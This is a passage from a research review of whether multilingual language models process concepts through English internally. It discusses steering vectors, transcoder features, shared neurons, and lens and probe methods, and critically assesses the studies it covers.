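|---|---|---|---|
| Sums such as 4=1+3 (Llama 2 and 3) | add the difference between "two" and "three" | 4=1+2+1 | over 90% of 846 |
| Python calls (Llama 2) | add the difference between "start" and "end" | range(end) becomes range(0, end) | 67% of 159 |
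| Images with two colours (Chameleon) | replace one colour's states with a vector for another colour | the model names the new colour | over 80% of 48 |

For animal recordings, adding the difference between two animal names changed how likely SALMONN was to call the animal a mammal.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* interprets the extra "+1" in the sums as a sign that the intervention changed the model's reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the model, having written "4=1+2", is continuing from that text as it would from any other, and "+1" is the obvious way to complete the sum. The "2" is good evidence that an English number word can change a numeral, but the "+1" adds little to that evidence.

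These interventions all worked with English words, but they do not show that English works better than other languages, because the experimenters did not try the Chinese or Spanish words for "two" or "red".

One experiment compared steering sentiment in English with steering it in the language of the text. Llama 3 continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts while the experimenters added the difference between the representations of "Good" and "Bad", or of the corresponding words in the text's language. The two methods were similarly effective. In Llama 2, English worked better in at least one case, which was steering Spanish text towards negative sentiment. Mean sentiment was 0.144 without steering, 0.143 with *Bueno* and *Malo*, and 0.097 with the English pair.

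Each of these vectors comes from one pair of words, so peculiarities of the pair matter. For example, *Bueno* and *Malo* are masculine forms and may carry information about gender that English "Good" and "Bad" do not, so a weak result for one Spanish pair is little evidence about Spanish in general.

### Why an English vector could win without translation

An English vector may be a better estimate of a direction that all languages share. The training data contains more English than French, so a model's hidden states for English sentences may be less noisy. English words also split into fewer tokens. In Llama 3.1, the English words in the dataset from Schut and colleagues average 1.39 tokens and the German ones 2.12, which may spread a German concept over several positions.

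As a hypothetical example, suppose that the shared direction for a topic has length 1. The English estimate adds an error of length 0.5 at right angles to it, and the French estimate adds one of length 1. After both vectors are rescaled to length 1, the English one has a component of $1/\sqrt{1.25} \approx 0.89$ along the shared direction and the French one $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. The English vector therefore pushes French text towards the topic about a quarter harder than the French vector does, only because the English sentences gave a more accurate estimate of the shared direction.

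A concept space biased towards English could also make interventions work better in English. If English text shaped the directions to which later layers respond most strongly, an English vector would lie along those directions, while part of a French vector would lie in directions to which the layers respond less. This explanation is compatible with the English-biased concept space described by Wendler and colleagues, and it doesn't require the model to form an English word either.

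Averaging vectors from several non-English languages can help separate the two explanations. At equal length, the average should match the English vector if English works better because its vectors are better estimates, but should do worse if the space itself favours English. In the example, averaging five independent vectors as poor as the French one reduces the error to $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$, which gives a component of 0.91 along the shared direction, larger than the English vector's. Switching to a Chinese-dominant model would not separate the explanations, because under both, Chinese should then work better.

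If a model translates concepts into English, it should sometimes confuse the two meanings of an English word such as "bank". One could test this by building a vector from French sentences about riverbanks (*rives*) and adding it while the model writes Chinese. The model should sometimes produce 银行, a financial bank, if it translates the concept into "bank", but 岸, a riverbank, if it uses the concept directly. Schut and colleagues did not run a test of this kind.

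### Longer vectors and pooled vectors

A third possible explanation is that English vectors are longer. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) built sentiment vectors from lists of positive and negative words. One vector used only English words, and the other pooled words from 11 languages. They tested both in Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, and counted a continuation as a success if it had the intended sentiment and stayed in the prompt's language.

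Pooling helped most in some languages with less training text. In Gemma 3, the success rate for Basque rose from 54.7% with English words to 60.7% with the pool, and the rate for Icelandic rose from 62.3% to 66.8%. The rate for German hardly changed (90.7% and 90.5%). In Qwen 3, the English vector worked better for Chinese, with a success rate of 53.4% against 48.0% for the pooled vector.

Laurent and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to Qwen's specialisation in Chinese, which they think makes its representations resist a multilingual mixture. This explanation is odd, because the pooled vector, which included Chinese words, did worse than the vector without them. The result looks more like evidence in favour of English. Another possible explanation is that the non-English word lists are automatic translations of the English one, with the English sentiment ratings left unchanged, so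 some of the pooled words may have been wrong or less emotional than their ratings suggest.

English vectors were also more likely to make the text collapse at high weights, particularly in Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2. Laurent and colleagues suggest that the models separate positive from negative words most sharply in English, which makes the English vector long, and that pooling shortens it. If so, the comparison by Schut and colleagues may partly reflect vector length. Their formula multiplies the raw difference between hidden states by a weight, so a longer English vector would have a larger effect at the same weight. Laurent and colleagues did not build vectors from each target language alone, so their study cannot show how much of the English advantage this explains.

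### Vectors of equal length

In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. To remove differences in length, they rescaled each vector to length 1, then applied them all at the same strength within each model. The models continued plain image captions, and another model judged whether each result contained the intended figure of speech. Across 408 combinations of model, figure of speech and pair of different languages, steering raised the share judged to contain it from 12.1% to 20.4%.

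They then compared a language's own vector with the average of the other languages' vectors. They also tested what was left of the language's own vector after removing its component along this average. The results for English text are the most informative, because the average in that case contains no English.

| Model | No steering | English vector | Average of other languages | Remainder of English vector |
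|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 10.2% | 21.9% | 29.8% | 8.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 11.6% | 25.6% | 31.5% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.1% | 23.2% | 24.3% | 15.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 19.8% | 21.7% | 23.3% | 18.4% |

The average of the other languages' vectors steered English text better than the English vector did in all four models, though only slightly in two of them. The remainder of the English vector did about as well as no steering, or worse. These results are expected if each language's vector is a noisy estimate of a shared direction, and hard to explain if English vectors have a special influence on the model.

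The pattern was less uniform across all six languages. The average matched or beat a language's own vector in 15 of 24 cases, and the nine cases where it did worse all involved Chinese, Bengali or Italian text. The remainder was weaker than the full vector in all 24 cases.

Better estimates alone don't easily explain the results for Bengali. In Qwen 3 8B, vectors from Bengali raised the rate in other languages by an average of 18.9 points, compared with 6.7 for vectors from German, which the model has presumably learned better. Part of the gap arises because each average excludes the source language's own text, and Bengali text barely responded to steering while German text responded most. Based on the average gain for each target language, equally good vectors would have raised the rate by about 13.5 points from Bengali and 9.5 from German. The Bengali vectors still did better than this,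 so the amount of training text can't be the only thing that makes a vector good.

The examples used to build the vectors may matter as much as the language. Liu and colleagues contrasted figurative sentences with image captions, so a vector could also represent "less like a caption". Averages built from the other figures of speech also raised the rate, which suggests that the vectors carry some general difference in style. A general style may transfer between languages more easily than the choice of a particular noun, which Schut and colleagues tested. Schut and colleagues' comparison would need to be repeated with vectors of equal length before its English advantage could be considered a property of the model's concept space.

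## Features shared across languages and the effect of the training mixture

Steering and activation patching do not show the steps a model takes from *fleur* to the concept of a flower. To trace them, researchers split the model's computation into smaller units and check which are active in more than one language. Some have also trained small models from scratch to vary the share of English in the training data while keeping the rest of the training the same.

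### Features and cross-layer transcoders

Many neurons, the single elements of a feed-forward network, respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, units that each stand for one recognisable thing, such as a word, a topic or the language of the text. They find features by training a second network, so which features they find depends partly on how they train it.

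A cross-layer transcoder is one such network. It acts as a substitute for all the feed-forward networks in a model. At each layer $\ell$, it takes the same input $h_\ell$ as the original feed-forward network and computes how active each feature is:

$$z_\ell = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\right)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a feature is either off or active to some degree. The transcoder then estimates the feed-forward output at layer $\ell'$ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

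$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

Training rewards close estimates and penalises using many features at once. Researchers then label each feature by reading texts that activate it. For a single prompt, they can draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are features and whose connections show how strongly one feature raises or lowers another. They remove the weak connections and group features with similar labels by hand.

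*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The graphs describe the substitute model rather than Haiku itself. They take the attention patterns from the original run as given and contain error terms that nobody can interpret. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The researchers therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in Haiku.

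### The opposite of "small" in three languages

When Haiku is given the unfinished sentence *The opposite of "small" is "* in English, French and Chinese, the three attribution graphs have much the same structure. Features for small size become active at "small", *petit* or 小, and antonym features become active at the end of the prompt. Together, these two groups activate features that favour words for "large". Other features respond to the language of the text around the quotation mark and determine whether the answer is "large", *grand* or 大.

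Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the graphs, 20 were active in all three prompts. Only 10 had enough influence to survive pruning in all three. The features are largely the same in each language, but their importance for the answer varies.

The researchers then replaced one group of features at a time:

| Features removed | Features added | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| antonym | synonym, from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
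| small size | heat, from an English prompt | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| the prompt's language | another language | the opposite of "small" in the other language |

This division is finer than the one Dumas and colleagues found with patching, because it also separates the operation from the word it applies to. However, in every language the answer changed only when the synonym features reached about four times their normal activation, and Lindsey and colleagues set them to six times. The added synonym and heat features also came from English prompts, so these tests do not show whether features from a Chinese prompt would control an English answer equally well.

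English has a special position in these graphs. The features that favour "large" in any language often have stronger direct connections to the English words than to the French or Chinese ones. Words in other languages depend more on additional features, such as one for saying "large" in French. The features for an English quotation mark mainly suppress other features that would otherwise suppress the English word, and do little to promote "large" directly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual and that English is its default output.

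That is close to the English-biased concept space of Wendler and colleagues, and it locates the bias in the connections from shared features to output words. As with the averaging test of Dumas and colleagues, the shared features could still stand for English words, which would make English a lexical pivot. An ambiguous English word such as "bank" could help test whether the features represent concepts or English words.

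To check whether the pattern extends beyond such short sentences, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages and each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. Translations shared more features than unrelated paragraphs did, mostly in the middle layers. The overlap was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

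### Small models with 90% English, 20% English and none

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's training mixture, so the graphs can't show whether English became the default because it made up more of the training text. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, with the rest divided equally among the other four languages. Another mixture had no English and a quarter of each of the others.

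The main models have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. For the four mixtures with English, Harrasse and colleagues also trained 4-layer models with about 69 million parameters on simple stories. All the models share a tokenizer built from equal amounts of each language. Even the mixture with 90% English contains 2.5% Chinese, about 19 times the share in Llama 2's training data, so none of these models is as dominated by English as Llama 2, whose middle layers decoded to "flower".

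For each transcoder feature $f$, the researchers counted the text sequences in each language in which the feature was active and converted the counts into shares $p_\ell(f)$. The multilingual score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5} \sum_{\ell} p_\ell(f) \log p_\ell(f)$$

A feature active in only one language scores 0, one active equally often in two languages scores 0.43, and one active equally often in all five scores 1.

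In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end, whatever the training mixture. Even the model trained without English followed this pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6, so shared features can form without English. This goes further than the results for the Japanese model LLM-jp, which was trained on plenty of English. In the 4-layer models, scores were similar in all layers. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum size for the pattern to appear, though the 4-layer models were also trained on different text.

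Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space an architectural property rather than a result of English dominance. The experiment supports this explanation for the existence of the space. But the score counts where a feature is active, not which output words it favours, so an English-biased concept space would produce the same curve. Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge that models trained mostly on English may still align with English.

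In their attribution graphs, when the next word was a content word, such as "seasons" after a list of the four seasons, the middle layers used groups of features active in many languages. When it was a preposition, as after *J'ai bu une tasse* ("I drank a cup"), the features remained largely specific to one language. Schut and colleagues similarly found English equivalents before French nouns but not before *du*.

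Languages can still share features for grammatical concepts. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that features for number, gender and tense in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B often serve many languages. Removing only the multilingual features reduced a classifier's performance to near chance across languages. A model may therefore use a common feature for "plural" but separate features to choose between *de* and "of".

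### The features that choose the output language

The late layers of the 12-layer models contain a few features active on 50–100% of the tokens in one language. Input tokens and early-layer features activate them almost directly. Harrasse and colleagues switched off the late features of one language and added those of another, taken from a translated prompt. Words in the new language then ranked higher among the model's predictions. The correct word usually ranked first only after the researchers also changed other features or tried a range of strengths, so the late features only partly determine the answer.

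The dominant language had fewer of these very active features than the others, which fits the idea that English is a default that needs no special signal. Harrasse and colleagues also report that 77–84% of the features specific to other languages overlap with those specific to English, and that the overlap grows with the share of English. But the paper defines a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language, so a feature can be specific to two languages only if those sequences are split exactly in half between them. The overlap figures must therefore measure something else, and they are poor evidence that English pulls the other languages towards it.

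### Why the shared space does not make languages equal

English had an advantage even in the model trained on 20% of each language. To find the cause, Harrasse and colleagues examined prompts that the models completed correctly in English but not in other languages. Given the Arabic version of *The opposite of "men" is "*, the model with 90% English did not activate a group of features about men and women that was active in most other languages. A competing group that copies "men" from the prompt dominated instead. The missing group did appear in Arabic in the model with 50% English. Even in the 20% model, the features needed for such tasks were more active in English than in other languages.

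Tokenization is part of the explanation, even though the tokenizer was balanced. Arabic words took 1.97 tokens on average and English words 1.53, and 89% of the Arabic fragments carried no meaning, compared with 58% of the English ones. The model has to reassemble Arabic words in the layers up to layer 3 before it can do much with them. Languages whose words were split more had weaker links from their tokens to the features needed for the task (a correlation of −0.82).

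Further training in Arabic, Chinese or German changed the late layers most, making their features favour words of the new language more strongly. Harrasse and colleagues infer from this that the original models had the shared features but used them too weakly and expressed the result poorly.

This account plausibly explains how a language can benefit from a shared space and still do worse, but the causal evidence for it is weaker than the descriptions suggest. The researchers repaired failed answers by strengthening the "men and women" features and weakening the copying features, searching for strengths that worked. This might well produce "women" whatever had caused the failure, because it pushes the model towards women and away from the word "men".

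### Parameters that every language needs

A different way to look for shared components is to remove parts of a model and see which languages suffer. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, did this in 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They use "neuron" for any row or column of a parameter matrix. A neuron $n$ belongs to language $\ell$ if setting it to zero changes the model's output vector $M(x)$ by at least a threshold $\sigma$ for every text $x$ in a sample of that language:

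$$\left\lVert M(x) - M_{\setminus n}(x) \right\rVert_2 \ge \sigma \quad \text{for all } x \in \ell$$

The sample contained 1,000 sentences each in English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. A neuron is "shared" if it belongs to all six languages and "exclusive" if it belongs to at least one but not all. The name "exclusive" is misleading, because a neuron needed for five languages would count as exclusive to each of them.

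Shared and exclusive neurons each made up roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons. Switching off either group did serious damage, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. Within a model family, newer models of similar size had a higher ratio of shared to exclusive neurons, and this ratio correlated strongly with their scores on multilingual tests (0.92 on average).

The shared neurons also became more important. In Llama 1 and the Qwen 1.5 models, removing a shared neuron raised perplexity about as much as removing an exclusive one. In the Qwen 2.5 models, removing a shared neuron often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more. Perplexity exaggerates such differences because it grows exponentially with the prediction loss. Suppose the loss is 2, and removing one group of neurons raises it by 3 while removing another raises it by 9. The increase in perplexity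 is then about 425 times as large for the second group, although the loss rose only three times as much.

Chen and colleagues interpret the trend as the emergence of abstract thought. The measurements show that newer models rely more on parameters needed for all six languages, but a parameter can be essential for reasons unrelated to concepts. For example, Cancedda badly damaged Llama 2 by removing a few directions that mainly regulate attention, and a neuron with that function would count as shared in these measurements.

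Chen and colleagues also tested their interpretation by training only some of the neurons on general text. In Llama 3.1 8B, where shared neurons were already highly important, training the exclusive neurons raised scores on mathematics questions by 4.0 points on average. In the 3B model, where shared neurons were moderately important, training the shared neurons worked better (5.7 points against 3.6). These results fit the idea that well-developed shared neurons gain little from further training. But in the 1B model, which had the least developed shared neurons, training the exclusive neurons again worked better (4.2 against 3.1). Some of these differences may be noise, since training random neurons in the 3B model raised German scores by 6.0 points.

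### Language information in the middle layers

Martins and Dunn present the clearest challenge to language-agnostic middle layers. They argue that language-specific "features", meaning information in averaged hidden states rather than transcoder features, are everywhere in Llama 3.2 1B. They found that Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences form separate clusters, and they trained a classifier for each layer to recognise about 200 languages from such averages. The F-score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1, was 0.91 in the first layer and at least 0.88 in every layer.

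The words themselves could reveal the language, so Martins and Dunn also tested 70 sentences that could be either Portuguese or Spanish, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week"). They placed an unambiguous Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each one and averaged only the hidden states of the ambiguous sentence. The average moved towards the language of the preceding sentence, and the shift was larger in the middle layers than in the first and last. The hidden states of the same words therefore depend on the language of the context. Without any context, the ambiguous sentences were nearer to Portuguese in the first layers and moved towards Spanish from layer 4.

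Harrasse and colleagues found the usual rise and fall of multilingual features in this model. The two results are compatible because a transcoder needs features only for what the feed-forward networks read and write. Information about language can pass through the middle layers in the residual stream without the feed-forward networks there using it. At least some of it must do so if late features are to read the language from early ones. Martins and Dunn accept that their results do not rule out shared concepts in the same layers.

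### How a second language changes English concepts

A shared space may also depend on which languages share it. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this with 40 models of 310 million parameters each. They trained some only on English and others on English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and German. All the models used the same architecture, tokenizer and source of training text.

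The motivating example is "wedding dress", which a model might place nearer to white or to red depending on its second language. For each model, Mukherjee and colleagues took 50 such contrasts and measured where 1,000 English concepts fell along the line between the two ends. They then compared models:

$$\Delta D = D(\text{English-only}, \text{bilingual}) - \bar{D}(\text{English-only}, \text{English-only})$$

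$D$ is the average difference in position. The second term is the usual difference between English-only models that vary only in their random starting point. A positive $\Delta D$ means the bilingual model differs from an English-only model by more than chance variation in training would produce.

The difference was positive in all 32 comparisons, though some estimates were imprecise, and it was largest in the middle layers on average. It was present by the first saved checkpoint, after 500 steps. Körner and colleagues similarly found a shared space early in the training of EuroLLM. If models kept separate concepts for each language, one would not expect training on a second language to move the English ones. The result therefore fits a shared space whose contents depend on the training languages.

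The size and cause of the effect are uncertain. When the two models had seen the same amount of English, the median difference was 0.16 (0.18 with different English documents), but the bilingual model had trained for twice as long, which could explain the difference. When total training was equal, the median was 0.53 (0.32 with different English documents), but the bilingual model had seen half as much English, which could also explain the difference. In twelve published examples, the same concept moved in opposite directions with different second languages, which suggests that the language itself has an effect. However, each language and setting had only one bilingual model, so some of those movements may be due to chance.

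Mukherjee and colleagues also stress that the difference remains after the models are aligned by rotating one model's space to fit the other's on 3,000 common words. But a rotation preserves every length and angle within a model, so it cannot alter this measure, and two different rotations gave identical results. Changes were smaller on other measures. Averaged over 16 comparisons, disagreement about a concept's 25 nearest neighbours exceeded chance variation by only 0.015 in the deeper layers, less than the 0.029 in the input vectors. The models had also trained on at most about 100 million tokens, very little by current standards, and the study did not test whether the differences affect the text they generate.

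### Matched features that are not always interchangeable

Most of the evidence for shared features shows that they are active in several languages. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also tests whether a shared feature's value in one language can replace its value in another. For each layer studied, the researchers trained one ordinary sparse autoencoder and one with an additional objective that rewards similar features for the same problem in different languages. They then copied the values of shared features from a run in one language into a run in another and measured how much the output changed.

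The additional objective made the features of different languages look more alike in nearly every layer, but it did not consistently make them more interchangeable. The gap between similarity and interchangeability was widest where the ordinary autoencoder found little sharing, such as in the middle layers of Llama and Phi, and in Gemma, where it found a great deal. This is partly a warning about the method, since an autoencoder trained to favour similarity can produce similar labels for things the model uses differently. The warning also applies to the scores of Harrasse and colleagues and to the overlap that Lindsey and colleagues measured in translated paragraphs, because both count only whether a feature is active.

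Swapping in values from the same problem in another language disturbed the output less than swapping in values from a different problem in 86% of comparisons, and less than random values in 93%. With the additional objective, features passed the different-problem test every time, compared with 71% for ordinary features. The percentages are consistent with only 14 comparisons per test, so the last difference may be seven out of seven versus five out of seven.

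### Which kinds of language-agnosticism the results support

Martins and Dunn's results are direct evidence that hidden states carry information about language, and none of the other studies supports the view that they carry none.

The best evidence here that concept and language are independent comes from the swaps on Haiku, which used a very simple sentence. Changing the language left the operation and the operand intact, and changing the operation or the operand left the language intact. The language swaps in the small models also suggest independence, but they needed more adjustment. *Double Trouble* compares concepts between models and only in English, so it does not test independence. A model's representation of BOOK could depend on which languages it was trained on and still be separate from the language of the prompt.

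The swaps on Haiku are again the strongest evidence for interchangeability, followed by the removal of shared grammatical features in Llama 3 and Aya 23. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* supports it only in part. The scores of Harrasse and colleagues and the shared neurons of Chen and colleagues show that languages use common components, which is probably necessary for interchangeability but not sufficient to establish it. Harrasse and colleagues have released their models and transcoders, so the Haiku swaps could be repeated on models trained with different shares of English, using features from English, Arabic and Chinese prompts.

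## Why methods of identifying a model's internal language disagree

The logit lens decodes the middle layers of Llama 2 into English words, yet a classifier can recognise the language of a text from any layer of Llama 3.2 1B. The two methods use different evidence. The logit lens shows which words a hidden state decodes to, while the classifier uses the state's position among the clusters formed by texts in known languages.

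Decoding and clustering can disagree because decoding uses only part of the hidden state, and the rest can still determine which cluster the state lies in. A state from a French sentence may therefore lie among other French states but decode to an English word.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues trace the failures of the logit lens to two causes. First, the remaining layers may add a constant that the model relies on but the lens leaves out. Second, the coordinates drift from layer to layer, so the further apart two layers are, the less similarly their hidden states vary. A few coordinates with extremely high variance make this drift worse because they appear in some layers and not in others. In Pythia 12B, two appear at layer 4.

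The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a matrix $A_j$ and a vector $b_j$ for each layer $j$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_j(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_j h + b_j)$$

The vector substitutes for the missing constant, and the matrix converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. Belrose and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train both on ordinary text to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Training starts from the plain logit lens and takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The trained lens predicts the model's final output much better than the logit lens does, and a correction learned for one layer usually also works on neighbouring layers.

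Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens because this aim could hide an English stage. In the invented two-coordinate example for *fleur*, the state (4, 0) gave "flower" a probability of 85%, and a later layer added (0, 2), which raised 花 to 79%. Suppose the state also has a third coordinate that has no direct effect on the output probabilities. It is 1 if the answer must be Chinese and 0 if it must be English, and the later layer adds twice its value to the second coordinate. A tuned lens can learn this step with one entry in its matrix. Given the state (4, 0, 1), the tuned lens would return 花 at 79%, while the logit lens would return "flower" at 85%.

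Both results are correct. The state contains the information that the answer must be Chinese, and the patching experiments suggest that Llama 2 7B has it at the last position from about layer 12. But the model has not yet converted it into a form that favours Chinese words. The tuned lens shows only how well a simple correction can predict the model's final output.

### The Gaussian mixture probe

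Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, avoid decoding. They tested mGPT and the 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, which have 24 layers each, on the same 100 sentences in nine languages. These included Czech and Icelandic, which neither model was trained on.

For each layer, they pooled the hidden states of all words in all nine languages and used principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. They kept just enough directions to cover 98% of the variance. They then described each language's states by a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with a centre $\mu$ and a spread $\Sigma$. If $N(h; \mu, \Sigma)$ is the density of such a cloud at the point $h$, the probability that $h$ belongs to language $T$ is

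$$P(T \mid h) = \frac{N(h; \mu_T, \Sigma_T)}{\sum_L N(h; \mu_L, \Sigma_L)}$$

A language's dominance score is the average of this probability over words from the other eight languages. If a model translates everything into English internally, words from other languages should often fall into the English cloud, giving English a high score.

In the middle layers, English scored about 0.10 in both models, much like the other languages. In the first and last layers, all scores were close to zero. Shani and Basirat conclude that the models keep languages apart in the early and late layers and use a shared space in between, with no single dominant language. The words most firmly in another language's cloud were mainly punctuation and names, and among English and French nouns they were mostly cognates and loanwords such as *club*. This pattern looks more like an effect of shared spelling than of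 translation.

Shani and Basirat's scores around the centre of both models are evidence that the probe could barely separate the languages in these layers, not that most words stayed in their own language's space. Shani and Basirat interpret a score of 0.1 to mean that each language dominates only about 10% of the words of the others, but a probe that could not tell the nine languages apart at all would give each a score of 1/9, or 0.11. Since the nine probabilities for a word add up to 1, the published scores also imply that a word's own language received an average probability of only about 15–20% in these layers.

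Hindi was the one language that stood out. When Shani and Basirat assigned each word in mGPT's middle layers to the language whose cloud it most likely belonged to, 15–35% of the words from every other language were assigned to Hindi, compared with less than 5% to English. They suggest that Hindi's punctuation or tokenization may explain this. Nobody proposes that Hindi is mGPT's internal language, so a language can be assigned many words from other languages without being a pivot. This will happen, for example, if its cloud is widely spread.

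Other geometric methods can give different results. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) moved the sentence representations of all languages into the space around one target language and measured how well they matched the target's own texts. By this measure, several languages, including English and Chinese, were dominant in the largest BLOOM model. This doesn't contradict Shani and Basirat, because the models in the two studies differ greatly in size, but "dominant" also has a different meaning in each study.

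### Several methods on the same hidden states

In August 2026, Bayazit and colleagues reported a direct comparison of the methods, covering up to 12 models and 27 languages. Some of their prompts had known answers: 16,146 for translating between nine non-English languages, 414 for copying a word, and 414 for filling a gap. For these, they scored the tokens that could begin the correct answer in each language, as Wendler and colleagues had done.

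Other prompts were open-ended, including 882 exam-style questions in ten languages other than English. These prompts had no list of answers to check, so the experimenters took hidden states from the middle of each prompt, generated short continuations from them with the logit lens or the tuned lens, and used a program to identify their language. They also fitted a Gaussian mixture to each layer, as Shani and Basirat had done.

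Each method gives a probability for every candidate language, and three measures summarise the result:

- **Dominance** is the probability of the likeliest language, whichever it is.
- **Pivot rate** is the share of prompts for which the likeliest language is not the language of the task.
- **Agreement** is the share of prompts for which two methods have the same likeliest language.

If a method assigns a French prompt 50% to English, 30% to French and 20% to Turkish, the dominance is 0.5 and the prompt counts as a pivot to English. Dominance here is not specific to any language, unlike the score of the same name in Shani and Basirat.

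On the open-ended prompts, the logit lens gave much more probability to English than the tuned lens or the mixture probe, which both favoured the language of the task. The logit lens and the mixture probe differed most between the halfway and three-quarter points of the network. The gap was especially large in Llama 3.1, where the logit lens still gave English a substantial share while the mixture probe already favoured the prompt's language.

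The logit lens also showed more English on these open-ended prompts than on the prompts with known answers. Bayazit and colleagues infer that English words remain available when the answer is open. The scoring probably also contributes. When tokens are checked against a list of answers, only words such as "flower" count as English, but a program that identifies languages will also count a stray "the". If the lens is biased towards frequent tokens, as Cancedda's results suggest, the change in scoring alone would raise the amount of English counted.

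The other methods are also biased toward particular languages. The tuned lens learns to predict the output, so it tends to find the output language. The mixture probe learns what hidden states look like for texts in each language, so it tends to find the language of the text the model has just read. If a question and its answer are in French, both methods would be biased toward French even if the model used English in its intermediate layers.

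### Llama 2, Aya-23, Apertus and OLMo-2

The mixture probe gives quite different layer-by-layer patterns for these four models. The table orders the models by accuracy on the exam questions, which Bayazit and colleagues use to measure multilingual ability.

| Model | Accuracy | Dominance under the mixture probe | Pivots under the mixture probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.7% | drops near the start, recovers in the middle to late layers | to English and other languages |
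| OLMo-2 7B | 33.8% | high in nearly all layers | few confident ones |
| Aya-23 8B | 40.1% | drops near the start, recovers in the middle to late layers | a marked but temporary rise in English |
| Apertus 8B | 53.1% | low until a late rise | almost all to languages other than English |

The results for Aya-23 show that the mixture probe can also detect English. The pivots in Apertus are harder to interpret because they are to languages other than English and the prompt's language, and in some cases one of these languages receives more probability than the prompt's own. This might be a sign of several latent languages, but it could also be an artefact like Hindi in mGPT.

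OLMo-2 shows the disagreement most clearly. It was trained almost entirely on English, and under the logit lens its hidden states decode to English more often than they lie among English states. Under the mixture probe, its languages remain in separate regions throughout the network. A researcher could therefore conclude that OLMo-2 works in English from the logit lens alone, or that it keeps languages separate from the mixture probe alone.

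The subject of a question made little difference to these patterns, but the number of candidate languages had more effect. With 21 candidates instead of nine, dominance was generally lower and the pivot rate higher, because the probability was spread over more languages. Two studies with different lists of languages can therefore report different pivot rates for the same model.

### Changes during training

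Bayazit and colleagues used public checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Apertus to repeat the measurements at ten points between about 210 billion and 4 trillion training tokens. They counted a pivot as confident if a language other than the prompt's had a probability of at least 0.6.

In OLMo-2, dominance under the mixture probe was high from the first checkpoint. Under decoding, it settled over the first 20–30% of training, while the rate of confident pivots rose slowly. The model apparently separated its languages early and continued to tend to decode to English. In Apertus, results from both methods changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of training, after which dominance in the late layers reached about 0.9.

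Agreement between decoding and the mixture probe remained low throughout for both models, especially Apertus. This is surprising because, on the exam questions, both methods gave the prompt's language a substantial average probability in the late layers of the finished Apertus. The checkpoint tests used other texts, which may explain some of the difference. Two methods can also disagree about individual prompts even when their averages match, so similar bar charts are weak evidence that they detect the same thing.

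Bayazit and colleagues expected instruction tuning, which further trains a model to follow requests, to push models towards English because the tuning examples are often less multilingual than the original training text. They found little systematic shift. Base models differed much less from their tuned versions than early checkpoints did from late ones.

### Why more comparisons cannot pick a winner

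None of these experiments can show which method is right, because no hidden state is labeled with its true latent language. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own results. Even if all the methods agreed, they could share a bias. Activation patching avoids the problem because it does not assign a language to a state, but Bayazit and colleagues did not include it in the comparison.

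Researchers can also compare the measurements with the model's behavior. If a measure captures how much a model shares between languages, models that score high on it should also transfer more of what they learn in English to other languages. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann ran this test in September 2026 on 21 base models from five families. They trained each model on five tasks in English, such as reading comprehension and topic classification, tested it in up to nine other languages, and averaged the results into a transfer score.

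They compared four measures of sharing, using ten languages:

- **Interlingual local overlap (ILO)** finds the five nearest neighbours of each token's hidden state and scores how often they come from several other languages.
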